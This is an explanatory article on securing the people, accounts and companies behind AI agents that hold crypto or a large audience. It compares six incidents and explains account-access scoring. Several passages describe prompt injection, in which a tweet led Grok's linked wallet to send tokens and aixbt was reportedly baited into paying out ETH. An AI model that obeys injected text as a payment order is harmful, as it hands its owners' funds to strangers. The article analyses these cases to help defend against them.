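# Securing the people, accounts and companies behind AI agents that hold money or influence

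## AI agents that hold money or an audience, and the people behind them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to answer questions and to take actions, such as searching the web, running code or placing an order. Some agents can also send money, or post from an account with enough followers for a post to move a price. An *asset-holding agent* is an AI system that can do either by its own actions. Its *operator* is the person or team who runs it and holds the accounts it depends on. A language model has no phone or passport and cannot open a bank account, so whatever the agent appears to own is held in a person's account at some company.

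Companies that sell wallets for agents sometimes blur the difference between automation and autonomy. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists as a misconception that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet automates trading and payment so that no person has to approve each step, but whoever administers the servers can still switch the agent off.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the developer Andy Ayrey ran on the social network X, held about $1.8 million in tokens in late 2024, around the time an outsider took over Ayrey's X account. Its posts about a token could also lead followers to buy it. According to Coin360, Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, funded the agent Lobstar Wilde with about $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, in February 2026 and left it to trade in public with the aim of reaching $1 million. Supporters also gave it roughly 5% of the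 supply of $LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token that people trade on jokes and hype) associated with the agent.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a crypto wallet created by Bankr, a service that carries out crypto transactions on instructions people post on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. By May 2026 Grok's wallet held tokens worth at least $150,000, and nobody at xAI administered it.

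### How far agent payments have spread

Most agents with money hold far less. A developer typically gives the agent an allowance in stablecoins, which are tokens that a company issues and promises to redeem for a dollar each. The agent spends the allowance on data, computing or help from a stronger model. The most widely used payment method is x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A server responds to a request with a price, and the agent's software repeats the request with a signed payment attached.

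*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis. On Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, the running total of x402 payments stood at about 1,500 in the middle of 2025 and had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

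Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google have joined the foundation that looks after x402. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). In November it launched a new version of Visa CLI, its own wallet for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Wallet MCP for AI-Agent Blockchain Transactions*, from December, describes a tool that lets an agent check a wallet's holdings, start transactions and send funds.

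The 138 million figure greatly overstates independent trade, though. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. In 21% of them, payer and recipient were the same wallet or belonged to a closed loop. In another 64%, both belonged to one cluster of linked wallets, which might mean faked activity or a platform's internal bookkeeping. Independent trade was worth between $187,861, the amount shown to have reached a named service, and $20.3 million, the amount that could not be shown to be faked. Inflating the count is cheap because the intermediaries who submit the payments also cover the network fees.

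Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, studied the same question for the analytics company TRM Labs, using different tests on three blockchains. Of $25.6 million that looked like commerce, between 0.6% and 7.5% (roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million) looked like the work of agents. Hodge acknowledges that the test may miss agents that repeatedly pay one service. Adams (2026), in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?*, reported that x402 volume had fallen 93% during 2026. This is compatible with Chainalysis's steep curve, which shows a cumulative count and so cannot fall.

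Agents have gained the ability to pay much faster than they have gained money. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 agent identities in a public registry in August 2026, and 11.64 million x402 payments over 30 days that totaled $639,049, or about five and a half cents each. An agent that spends at that rate has little to steal beyond the balance it keeps for payments. The attractive targets are the few agents with a treasury or a following. Some of the software that all these agents rely on is immature. Jin and colleagues also sorted 377 problems that developers had reported in such projects, and missing security controls were the most common. Only a little over half of the problems they followed up had received a substantive response.

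### From the model's output to the outside world

Suppose an agent needs to pay a supplier $20. The model writes text in a fixed format, giving the amount and the recipient's address. This text does not move any money itself. A program on a server the operator rents reads it and sends the request to a wallet provider, a company whose software creates wallets and signs their transactions. The program uses an API key, which is like a long password for software, to prove that it is authorized. If the operator has set a *spending policy*, a set of enforced rules on how much the wallet may send, to whom and how often, the request must comply with it.

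The provider's system then signs the transfer with the wallet's *private key*, a secret number that controls the funds at that address. The blockchain accepts any transfer with a valid signature, whoever caused the signing. Its computers add the transfer to a shared ledger, usually within seconds or minutes. An x402 payment also involves a facilitator, a company that checks the signed authorisation, submits it and pays the fee. No person looks at the payment at any stage, and Hodge points out that this sequence has no place for a confirmation step, a hold or a review queue.

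Some operators store the private key on their own server, while others leave it with a *custodian*, a company that holds the keys to someone else's assets. A *multisignature wallet* needs several separate approvals, for example two of three, before money moves. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) discusses a widely used one, Safe, which protects against the theft of a single key and lets the operator separate the party that proposes a payment from the party that approves it. For example, an agent could propose payments that people then approve.

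To post on X, the agent's model writes the text, the operator's program sends it to X with an access token that stands in for a password, and X publishes it. Anyone who signs in to the account through a browser can also post, and followers see no difference. The security of the agent's posts therefore depends on how people sign in to the account and how X handles requests from people who say they are locked out.

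*Multi-factor sign-in* requires something beyond the password, such as a code from a text message or an app. The strongest common option is a *security key*, a physical device that proves identity cryptographically and does not work on a fake site. *Account recovery* is how a service lets in someone who can no longer sign in normally, often through a link sent to an email address or a code sent to a phone number. If automatic recovery fails, a caller may ask for a *support override*, where the company's staff reset access or remove a protection by hand. These routes can be much weaker than the sign-in method, so the email inbox and phone number behind an account need as much care as the account itself.

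In practice, whoever the mobile carrier believes is the customer controls the phone number. In a *SIM swap*, an attacker has a victim's number moved to their own SIM card, so they receive the victim's calls and codes. If the email address ends in the operator's own domain name, it may also depend on the *registrar*, the company that sells and manages the domain, because the domain's records determine which server receives the mail. The registrar in turn depends on a *registry*, the body that runs the whole ending, such as .fi. Many domains use *DNSSEC*, cryptographic signatures that let computers reject forged answers about where a domain points. DNSSEC does little if an attacker takes over the registrar account, because changes made from that account look genuine.

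| Party | What it holds for the agent | What the wrong person there could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Passwords, devices, authority to instruct every other party | Potentially everything below |
| Hosting provider, through its dashboard | The server, the agent's code and instructions, often its stored credentials | What the agent receives as instructions, and what its program sends |
| Email provider | The inbox for reset links and security alerts | Access to accounts that recover through that inbox |
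| Social platform | The account, its followers, its access tokens | What the agent appears to publish |
| Mobile carrier | The phone number | Who receives calls and sign-in codes |
| Registrar, and the registry above it | The domain name | Where web visitors and email go |
| Wallet provider or custodian | The private key, or the power to use it | Whether money moves, and to whom |

An operator who secures their own sign-in at each of these companies is still partly exposed, because each company has employees or contractors who can change a customer's account.

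### Misled models and takeovers

On 4 May 2026 Bankr sent 3 billion DRB tokens from the Grok-linked wallet to a stranger because of *prompt injection*, text that an AI system reads as data but obeys as an instruction. Someone induced Grok to publish a reply on X, and Bankr's software acted on that reply as a payment order. Nobody stole a private key, as CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* stresses. Estimates of the loss depend on the token price. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* also gives a value near $174,000 at the time of the transfer, OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000.

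Bankr's founder said that an earlier version of its agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but that the block was lost in a full rewrite of the software. Bankr has since added a stricter block. It also offers account owners API keys with narrower permissions, limits on which internet addresses may use a key, and a switch that stops the agent from acting on X replies. About 80% of the money was returned. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, disputes that this was a gesture of goodwill. It told BeInCrypto that the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details.

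A user on X asked the agent Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, with no hidden instruction, and it sent $LOBSTAR tokens that supporters had given it. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that the agent sent $250,000 worth instead of a small tip, and that the person using an agent is responsible for such errors.

In both cases every account stayed with its rightful holder, and the fault lay in what a model produced or in what other software did with that output. In a *takeover*, an outsider instead targets the people and companies and gains working control of an account, domain, phone number or wallet. The model may work perfectly throughout or play no part, so training it better would not stop a phone carrier from handing a customer's number to an attacker.

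The Grok case involved a misled model, but the wallet was also exposed to account takeover. Bankr's team said the wallet was tied to Grok's X account, so "whoever controls that account controls the wallet." Anyone who took over the X account could have taken the tokens without a prompt injection. Bankr also said that it neither held the keys nor had custody of the wallet, yet its software sent the transfer. An operator should therefore ask each provider who can cause a transaction to be signed, not only who holds the key.

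CryptoSlate argues for lists of permitted recipients and caps on spending, enforced by code outside the model. A cap limits losses from both agent errors and theft, but it works against a thief only if the thief can't change it. If the sign-in that runs the agent can also raise the cap, anyone who takes over that sign-in can remove the protection.

### Why some payments can come back

Someone whose bank balance is stolen can ask the bank to put things right, but no institution has that job on a public blockchain. The network checks that a transfer has a valid signature, but not how the signature was obtained. Once the network's computers have agreed on the ledger, undoing a transfer would require most of them to rewrite the record. Ordinarily the money returns only if the recipient sends it back, so recovery depends on counterparties, public pressure or the police, as CryptoSlate notes of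 the Grok case.

Stablecoins are a partial exception, because the company that issues one can usually freeze the tokens at a given address. Circle, which issues USDC, is therefore another party behind many agents, because Hodge found that USDC accounted for 99.6% of x402 value. But operators can't count on a freeze, since the issuer may not act in time and freezing tokens doesn't by itself return them. Fortune (2026) reported that many customers blamed Circle for failing to step in after thieves took funds from the crypto trading platform Drift and converted them to USDC.

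Card payments commonly take a day or more to settle, and the card network's rules let the cardholder's bank dispute a payment and pull the money back from the merchant's side, which is called a chargeback. Bank transfers are harder to reverse. The sending bank can ask for the money back, but this is most likely to work while the money is still in the receiving account, and instant transfers leave little time for that. US law also protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but this protection generally does not cover business accounts.

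Agents complicate disputes even over payments that can be reversed. A dispute over an unauthorised payment depends on whether the customer authorised it, and an operator who gave an agent a card or an account login has given at least some authorisation. How far that authorisation extends when the agent makes a mistake, or when an outsider instructs it through a stolen login, depends on the contract and local law, so the operator needs an answer from the bank before the agent starts spending.

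## What published takeovers of AI agents show

Six cases from October 2024 to the summer of 2026 have enough published detail to compare. Four were attacks on an agent with money or a following, or on the company that runs one. The fifth involved the account names of a program that many people use to run agents, and the sixth involved a social network where agents post. Most of the detail comes from the victims, so the source matters in each case.

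### Truth Terminal's creator, October 2024

The outsider in this case took over the personal X account of Andy Ayrey, who created Truth Terminal. The agent posts from a separate account with Ayrey's approval, and he kept control of that account. But the agent's fame had made Ayrey's own account valuable. Truth Terminal had promoted a memecoin called GOAT, whose market value peaked at $940 million. When Ayrey's account posted the address of a new token, Infinite Backrooms (IB), at 01:50 UTC on 29 October, followers had some reason to think it was the next such coin.

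*Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token* (Thuo, 2024) attributes the takeover to a SIM swap at Ayrey's mobile carrier, but cites no statement from the carrier and no investigation. *Truth Terminal Creators X Hacked* (Khardia) describes the same events without giving a cause. The SIM swap has therefore been reported but not publicly confirmed.

Followers lost the money. The wallet that launched IB bought 124.6 million tokens for $38,400 at the start and sold them all within 45 minutes for about $602,500, a gain of roughly $564,000. Thuo reports a profit of over $600,000, which seems to leave out the purchase price. IB reached a market value of $25 million and then fell by 98%.

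None of these figures measures what followers lost. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, and it can far exceed what buyers have paid. The $564,000 covers one wallet's trades in one token, and the stolen account later promoted other tokens. It also advertised a Telegram group that promised free tokens to people who shared their wallet addresses.

Warnings from two accounts that the attackers didn't hold helped to limit the damage. Ayrey posted a video from a spare account saying he had lost control of his main one. Truth Terminal's account warned followers that it would never share token links, but in the same warning it told anyone who wanted to make money to read the "goatse gospels", which Khardia takes as another plug for GOAT. Operators should probably write any warning from an agent's account by hand. The warnings had little time to work,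 because the launch wallet had sold everything within 45 minutes.

Ayrey got his account back, lost it again while fraudulent links kept appearing, then regained it for good and deleted the posts. The first recovery therefore left a way back in, which neither article identifies. His team later said it had switched to security keys and stopped using phone codes. This removes the phone number from sign-in, but the number also has to be removed from the account recovery settings.

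An operator who lists the accounts an agent depends on could easily leave out a personal profile, since the agent runs without it. The list should also include any account that followers treat as speaking for the agent, even if the agent doesn't need it to run.

### aixbt, March 2025

aixbt is an agent that posts commentary on crypto markets. It has its own token, and people who hold the token can use a terminal that analyzes market sentiment. On 18 March 2025, 55.5 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) left a wallet that the agent's software could spend from. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts the break-in at 02:00 UTC and the loss at about $106,200.

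The maintainer of aixbt, who posts as rxbt, said that a hacker had got into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led to the transfer. He denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. But Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes a post in which the agent said it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon" and described the loss as a lesson about automating large transactions. Another of the agent's posts put the loss at 30 ETH. After the maintainer's statement, its posts stopped mentioning baiting and promised better security once the servers had moved.

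The summary of The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) says that the maintainer blamed malicious prompting, but the body quotes him denying this. The body then suggests that the attacker coaxed the agent through a series of social media posts. The article leaves open whether the affair was an exploit or a scam.

The maintainer's account of a break-in and the agent's posts about a bad order could both be partly right. The agent's software processes the text of replies queued in a dashboard. If that text caused the wallet program to pay out, an outsider got through the operator's sign-in and the automation then carried out an order it should have refused.

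Neither the maintainer's account nor the agent's posts are strong evidence. The maintainer's project has a traded token, which fell by more than 21% that day, and holders might forgive a break-in more easily than an agent that strangers can persuade to hand over its money. A language model writes the agent's posts, and unless the agent's program gives it the relevant logs, it has little to base an explanation on beyond the messages it has received. Some of those may have come from the attacker or from people speculating about the theft.

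Outsiders can't tell from the blockchain whether somebody stole access or misled the model, because the transfer looks the same either way. The dashboard's sign-in log, the record of who queued each reply and the wallet program's log could probably settle the question, but only the operator has them. The Block noted that no detailed technical breakdown existed at the time, and the AI Incident Database entry is based on a single news report. Outsiders will have the same problem with most agents.

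The uncertainty matters because the remedies differ. A stronger sign-in for the dashboard doesn't protect a model that follows strangers' instructions, and better screening of the model's input doesn't stop an intruder who can write to the queue directly. A transfer limit that the dashboard can't raise helps in both cases. Neither Protos nor The Block mentions such a limit at aixbt, before or after the theft.

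The loss was limited because the money was in what the project called a simulation wallet, which it used to build model portfolios. The maintainer said that the core systems were unaffected. His team paused the dashboard, switched servers and moved its keys. These steps fit his account of a break-in, but they would do little to help if people could trick the AI model into sending money.

### Bankr, May and July 2026

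The Grok-linked wallet lost its DRB tokens on 4 May 2026 without anyone taking over an account. About two weeks later Bankr, the service that had carried out that transfer, said a malicious user had accessed 14 of its users' wallets, one of which was tied to an AI assistant project. Bankr temporarily shut down its operations.

The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that Bankr promised to repay victims for losses of $150,000, which suggests that this was the total. Other coverage took $150,000 as the loss per wallet, which would come to $2.1 million if every wallet lost that much. Lists of AI thefts may use either figure, so readers may want to check which one they are seeing.

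How the attacker reached these 14 wallets remains unexplained. Some observers suspected that someone had manipulated Bankr's agent, as in the Grok case, but Bankr's advice to users suggests a different cause. Bankr warned that the attacker might have obtained a private key or a seed phrase (the list of words from which a wallet's keys can be rebuilt). It told users to stop using the affected wallets, create new ones, cancel approvals (standing permissions that let a program move a wallet's tokens) and monitor their devices.

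A company would give this advice if it suspected stolen keys. A wallet's key can't be changed like a password, so a wallet whose key has leaked can't be made safe again. The advice would do little against prompt injection alone, because a new wallet connected to the same software would be just as exposed. But Bankr said only that the attacker may have had a key, and its advice to monitor devices suggests that it hadn't ruled out a problem on the users' side.

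The shutdown may have kept the attacker from reaching more wallets. Bankr's promise to repay users moved the loss from them to the company. Another provider might be unwilling to repay users, or unable to if the theft is large, so an operator who wants this protection should look for it in the provider's contract.

SlowMist, a blockchain security firm, lists another takeover at Bankr in its record of attacks. The entry has no date, but it appears just above attacks from the second half of July 2026 in a list that seems to run from newest to oldest. Somebody took over Bankrbot, the X account of Bankr's own agent, and posted links to fake token giveaways. At the same time, a thief took about 1.5 billion BNKR, Bankr's token, from the project's own wallet and sold them. SlowMist puts the loss at $479,885, more than three times the May figure if the May figure was a total.

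SlowMist notes that the X account had a passkey on the device and that the wallet had no multi-factor sign-in. A passkey is a cryptographic credential stored on a phone or computer and, like a security key, it does not work on a fake site. An outsider took control of both the account and the wallet, even though the account had about the best sign-in protection available to ordinary users.

The entry is one sentence long and omits how the outsider gained control of the X account, so it isn't evidence that passkeys fail. The outsider may have got in through account recovery, an employee or a device that was already signed in, without defeating the sign-in itself. The entry also leaves unclear whether one takeover led to the other, which is worth checking because Bankr had tied Grok's wallet to Grok's X account.

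The safeguards Bankr added after the Grok theft address misleading input and leaked API keys, but they don't protect the sign-in to the company's own wallet. The three losses came within about three months, and at least two had different causes.

### OpenClaw's old names, January 2026

OpenClaw is free software for running a personal AI agent. People install it on their own computer, instruct it through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and give it the API keys and messaging accounts it needs. By early February 2026, it had more than 145,000 stars (bookmarks) on GitHub, where developers publish source code (Fortune, 2026). The project has no treasury, but anyone who could impersonate it could offer software to a very large number of people, many of whom would give that software their credentials.

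Its developer, Peter Steinberger, was calling it Clawdbot when it became popular. In an interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to the similar name and asked him to change it quickly. He had to move the X account, the web domains, the GitHub pages and the packages on npm, a public library from which developers install software. He chose Moltbot because he could get a set of domains for it.

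On X, Steinberger had two browser windows open, one to give up the old name and one to claim it for an empty account. Someone else registered it in the roughly five seconds between the two clicks. On GitHub, he renamed his personal account by mistake and lost that name in about 30 seconds. On npm, he had reserved the account but not the main package name, and someone took the package name while his upload was running. He says the lost X account promoted new tokens, and that both it and the lost GitHub account served malware.

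Steinberger had expected the platforms to hold a released name back for a while or forward visitors to the new one, but they did neither. No password or phone number was compromised. If an agent installs or updates its software from GitHub or npm, that company therefore also belongs on the operator's list of companies, next to the carrier and the registrar.

Most of this evidence comes from Steinberger himself. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* reported his complaints at the time, and Fortune repeats his account that people linked to cryptocurrency briefly hijacked his accounts. *Clawdbot’s rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, adds independent evidence of three lookalike domains, a copy of the project's code, and a polished website that named Steinberger as its author and displayed the real project's star count.

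The copied code was clean when Malwarebytes examined it. The company thought this was deliberate, because a harmless copy can win users' trust and then deliver something harmful in a later update. The harmful update was a prediction, and the article reports no victims of the copy.

Nobody has put a figure on the loss. Around the same time, a memecoin that other people had launched based on the project fell by 96% in a day, according to Protos. But Steinberger had always disowned the coin, and its fall may have had nothing to do with the seized accounts.

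Steinberger's recovery of his accounts depended on friends at X and GitHub who pushed for him. GitHub still needed a few hours, partly because of bugs in its own systems, and the X account took about a day. The npm package was even harder to recover because a different team handled it. Someone without those contacts would presumably have waited longer in the support queue, with the impostor's posts left up. Steinberger says he came close to deleting the whole project.

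A few days later he renamed it again, to OpenClaw, and this time he prepared. He and several contributors listed every name they needed to claim and kept the new one secret. They created decoy names, and he watched X for any mention of the real one. He paid $10,000 for a business account on X so that he could claim a handle that had been unused since 2016. He also asked GitHub to switch everything over in one step. That didn't happen, so he switched GitHub first. He estimates that the planning took about 10 hours.

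Almost everything worked, except that a copy of the project's website served malware. Because of trademark rules, he also had to hand the old domains to Anthropic and couldn't redirect visitors from them, so people who follow an old link or search for the old name may still end up on a site he doesn't control. Malwarebytes similarly advises maintainers to register likely lookalike domains before announcing a new name, coordinate the changes, and watch for clones.

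### Moltbook's login tokens, January 2026

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. The cloud security company Wiz found that an outsider could read and change Moltbook's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and login tokens for 1.5 million agents. An outsider could use the tokens to post and send messages as any of those agents, including the best-known ones.

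The cause was a database without the rules that restrict each user to their own records. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the code. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each, so far fewer people were affected than the number of tokens suggests.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook made its first repair 83 minutes later. This protected the most sensitive records but still let outsiders edit posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. Moltbook needed four rounds of repairs, the last at 01:00 on 1 February, to close all the gaps. Before turning an agent back on, an operator should consider that the provider's first announced fix may be incomplete.

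Wiz describes what an outsider could have done and doesn't report that anyone hijacked an agent or stole money. But another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, so it can't have been very hard to find. A thief who copied the tokens might also have left no sign.

Wiz found that some private conversations on Moltbook contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text. Closing the database doesn't disable a key that someone has already copied, so the owners needed to cancel those keys and issue new ones. Steinberger thought the alarm was overdone. He said in the podcast interview that the worst outcome was a stranger posting nonsense from someone's agent, because nothing on the site was private. He was probably right about the worst outcome for most agents, but the credentials show that the site did hold private information.

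Operators could not have prevented this with better sign-in habits, because the platform held the tokens. They can limit the harm a leaked token does. A leak does little harm if the agent only chats on Moltbook. If an agent's software acts on messages from such a site and can also spend money, the operator is relying on the platform's security instead of their own.

### What six cases can support

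| Case | What the outsider controlled | What failed, and who says so | Loss | What limited it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal, October 2024 | Creator's personal X account | Phone number, through a SIM swap, according to Thuo | About $564,000 gained by one wallet; followers' total loss unknown | Warnings from two other accounts | Security keys, no phone codes |
| aixbt, March 2025 | Operator's dashboard, according to the maintainer | Dashboard access, according to the maintainer; the agent's posts blamed baiting | 55.5 ETH, about $106,200 | A wallet separate from core systems | New servers, new home for keys, dashboard paused |
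| Bankr, May 2026 | 14 users' wallets | Unexplained; Bankr warned of possible key theft | $150,000, probably in total | Shutdown; promise of repayment | Users advised to replace wallets |
| Bankr, about July 2026 | The company's X account and its own wallet | No multi-factor sign-in on the wallet, according to SlowMist; X account unexplained | $479,885 | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| OpenClaw, January 2026 | Old names on X, GitHub and npm | No protection for released names, according to Steinberger | No figure | Friends at the platforms | Second renaming planned in secret |
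| Moltbook, January 2026 | Nobody known; 1.5 million login tokens exposed | Missing database rules, according to Wiz | None reported | Repairs within three hours | Access rules added |

The table shows that each kind of failure is possible and roughly what one instance cost, but not how common any of them is. One reported SIM swap among six cases doesn't mean that phone numbers cause a sixth of takeovers. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many agents hold real money or an audience, which the public counts of agent identities and payments don't show. It would also require information about failed attacks, which operators rarely publish.

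Most published cases involve crypto, partly because crypto thefts are easy to see. Anyone can watch a wallet empty on a public blockchain, and a falling token price attracts reporters. If somebody misused an agent that pays suppliers with a company card, the loss would appear on a private statement, the bank might refund it, and the company would have little reason to tell anyone. The lack of such published cases is therefore very weak evidence that agents using cards or bank accounts are safer. The crypto cases also involve individuals and small teams with devoted followers, and a large firm would have different weaknesses.

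Within crypto, too, these takeovers make up a small share of the attacks that security firms record. Of the 20 attacks around the July entry in SlowMist's list, the firm classes only Bankr's as an account compromise. Seven came from flaws in smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain. This may understate the number of account takeovers, however, because SlowMist files several large thefts under leaked private keys, and a key can leak when someone takes over an employee's account.

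Several articles about one case may all rely on the same evidence. Protos and The Block both base their aixbt reports on posts by the maintainer and the agent's account. Fortune and Protos both rely on Steinberger for their reports of the seized names. Moltbook is the best documented of the six cases because Wiz examined the system itself and published the time of each repair, though it is the only case with no known victim.

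The published cases give the least evidence about remedies, because victims usually changed several things at once after the takeover, and nobody compared them with similar operators who changed nothing. Steinberger's two renamings come closest to a test, since the same person renamed the same project twice within days and faced the same opportunists. Preparation probably explains most of the difference in outcome, but he also had more help the second time and paid X for the handle he wanted. Better evidence on remedies, and on how often such attacks happen, has to come from the larger records of phone, domain and custody fraud, where most victims had no agent.

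## Mapping which accounts can unlock which

An *account access graph* is a diagram of which credentials and accounts are enough to open which others. Drawing one helps an operator find what a check of the agent's own sign-in would miss, such as Andy Ayrey's personal profile, the dashboard behind aixbt and OpenClaw's package name on npm. The graph also shows where losing one device would lock the operator out.

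Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues (2019), in *User account access graphs*, introduced the method for individual users. They argued that checking accounts one at a time misses weaknesses in the links between them. Some of those links are physical. For example, someone who can reach a letterbox may obtain credentials sent by post. Pöhn, Gruschka and Ziegler (2022), in *Multi-Account Dashboard for Authentication Dependency Analysis*, built the analysis into a KeePass password manager plugin that points out weak links and suggests improvements. Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security*, scored the Google and Apple accounts of 185 people on security, using three levels, and on the risk of *lockout*, using a new score. Lockout means the rightful owner loses access for good. An operator can work out both scores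 by hand.

### Two rules for the security score

The bottom layer of the map contains the things a person knows or has, such as passwords, phones and security keys. The accounts that these things open come next, followed by the accounts that other accounts open. Büttner and Gruschka score the bottom layer by type, on a scale inspired by American and European identity standards. Security keys and smart cards score high, codes from a text message or an authenticator app score medium, and passwords and PINs score low.

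Two rules produce every other score. If an account requires several things together, it gets the highest of their scores, because an outsider needs all of them, including the hardest. If it accepts any one of several things, it gets the lowest, because the outsider can choose the easiest. An account that requires a password and an app code therefore scores medium, but it scores low if it also accepts a reset link sent to an inbox that has only a password.

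The scale is only a ranking, so it doesn't show how much safer medium is than low, and two medium items together still score medium. The rules also don't account for a password and an app code being on the same phone, so two accounts with the same score can differ a good deal in practice. The score is most useful for finding the one route that lowers an account's score.

### A worked example

Take an invented operator, Dana, whose agent posts market commentary to a large following. She has a different password for every account, keeps them all in a password manager, and has registered her one security key everywhere. Three of her accounts matter here:

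- The registrar account opens with a password and the security key. The registrar's staff can also reset access by hand for a caller who reports being locked out. Büttner and Gruschka give no score for such a support override, so Dana scores it low, because she can't tell how carefully the staff check callers.
- The email account opens with a password and the security key. But the address ends in Dana's own domain, so whoever controls the registrar account can decide where new mail goes.
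- The agent's social account opens with a password and the security key. The platform also accepts a reset link sent to Dana's email, or a code sent to her phone.

Dana starts with the registrar account because the other two depend on it. The password and key together score high, and the override scores low. Either route opens the account, so the account scores low. The email account has one high route (the password and key) and one low route (the registrar), so it also scores low. The social account has a high route, a medium one (the text message) and a low one (the email), so it scores low too. Although Dana uses the strongest common sign-in on all three accounts, none scores better than an account with only a password.

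She can then remove one route at a time and recompute:

| Account | As Dana found it | Without the text-message fallback | Without the override | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Low | Low | High | High |
| Email | Low | Low | High | High |
| Agent's social account | Low | Low | Medium | High |

Removing the text-message fallback first, as many operators would because its weakness is well known, closes a real route but changes none of Dana's scores while the override remains. Once the override is gone, the text message is the weakest route left, and removing it raises the social account's score to high. Dana should recompute her scores after every change, because a different route may then be the weakest. If her registrar accepted only app codes as a second factor, all three accounts could score no higher than medium, however well she protected the other two.

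Dana may not be able to remove the override herself. If the registrar refuses to switch it off, she can move the domain to one that will. She could also change the social account's recovery email to an inbox that doesn't depend on the domain, but then she has to map that inbox too.

A high score means only that the map contains no weaker route. Dana's map leaves out the staff of her email provider and of the social platform, who may well have similar powers. Peter Steinberger got OpenClaw's lost names back because friends at X and GitHub pushed for him, so people inside those companies can evidently move an account name between holders. If Dana adds every company's staff and scores them all low, every account scores low and the map no longer helps her choose what to fix. A workable compromise is to score a staff override low until the company explains what its staff can reset, what evidence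 they require, and whether they wait and notify the account holder first. A company with strict answers to all three could reasonably earn a medium.

### How often the second factor adds nothing

Large websites have flaws similar to those in Dana's arrangement. Wang, Arora and Reiter (2025), in *The 2FA Illusion*, applied the same and/or logic to 50 major websites in shopping, social media, entertainment, finance, travel and email. Between August and October 2024 they opened accounts, signed in and reset the passwords, then turned on two-factor sign-in and tried everything again. A second researcher repeated each step.

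Of the 50 sites, 33 offered two-factor sign-in. At 12 of those, one item other than the password was enough to get in, because the site accepted it both as the second factor and for resetting the password. At 21 of the 33, a person could reset the password with one factor even after turning on two-factor sign-in.

Wang and colleagues withheld the names of the weak sites, and the sites may have changed their rules since 2024. They didn't test support staff, and their categories don't include registrars or wallet providers for agents. An operator therefore can't look up what a given supplier asks for in a reset and has to run the reset procedure on their own account to find out.

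The same researchers distinguish between what is sufficient to open an account and what is necessary. Sufficient items are all a thief would need. A necessary item is part of every route, so the account stays safe as long as only the owner holds it. At the start, none of Dana's accounts had a necessary item. After both changes, every route to all three requires her security key, as she wanted, so losing the key would lock her out of all three.

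### Scoring the risk of lockout

Before the changes, Dana had three independent ways back into the social account: her password and key, her phone, and the registrar's staff. Afterwards she has one. Büttner and Gruschka's lockout score measures this loss. A higher score means a lower risk. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down every combination of physical things that opens the account. A password counts as the place where its owner keeps it, such as a password manager or the owner's memory.
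2. Strike out any combination that contains a smaller one that already works.
3. Count how many of the remaining combinations each item occurs in, and give the item the value 1 divided by that number.
4. Take the lowest value within each combination, and add up the results.

Büttner and Gruschka give the example of an account that opens with a memorized password and a tablet, a memorized password and a phone, or the phone alone. They drop the combination of password and phone because the phone is enough by itself. Each item occurs once in the two remaining combinations, so the score is 1 + 1 = 2. The earlier formula by Pöhn and colleagues did not drop redundant combinations and gave 1.5, which is hard to interpret.

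Dana's social account scored 3 at first, counting the registrar's staff as a route that works if they agree to help. With the text message and the override gone, it scores 1. She can raise the score by buying spares, but the choice of spare matters:

| What Dana has | Combinations that work | Values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One password store, one key | Store + key | 1 each | 1 |
| One password store, two keys | Store + key A; store + key B | Store ½, keys 1 each | ½ + ½ = 1 |
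| Two password stores, two keys | Either store with either key, so four | ½ each | 4 × ½ = 2 |

Buying a second key doesn't change the score, because Dana still can't get in if she loses her only copy of the passwords. The formula accounts for this by dividing each item's value among its combinations, so that no item contributes more than 1 in total. If she also makes a second copy of the passwords, she is locked out only if she loses both copies or both keys.

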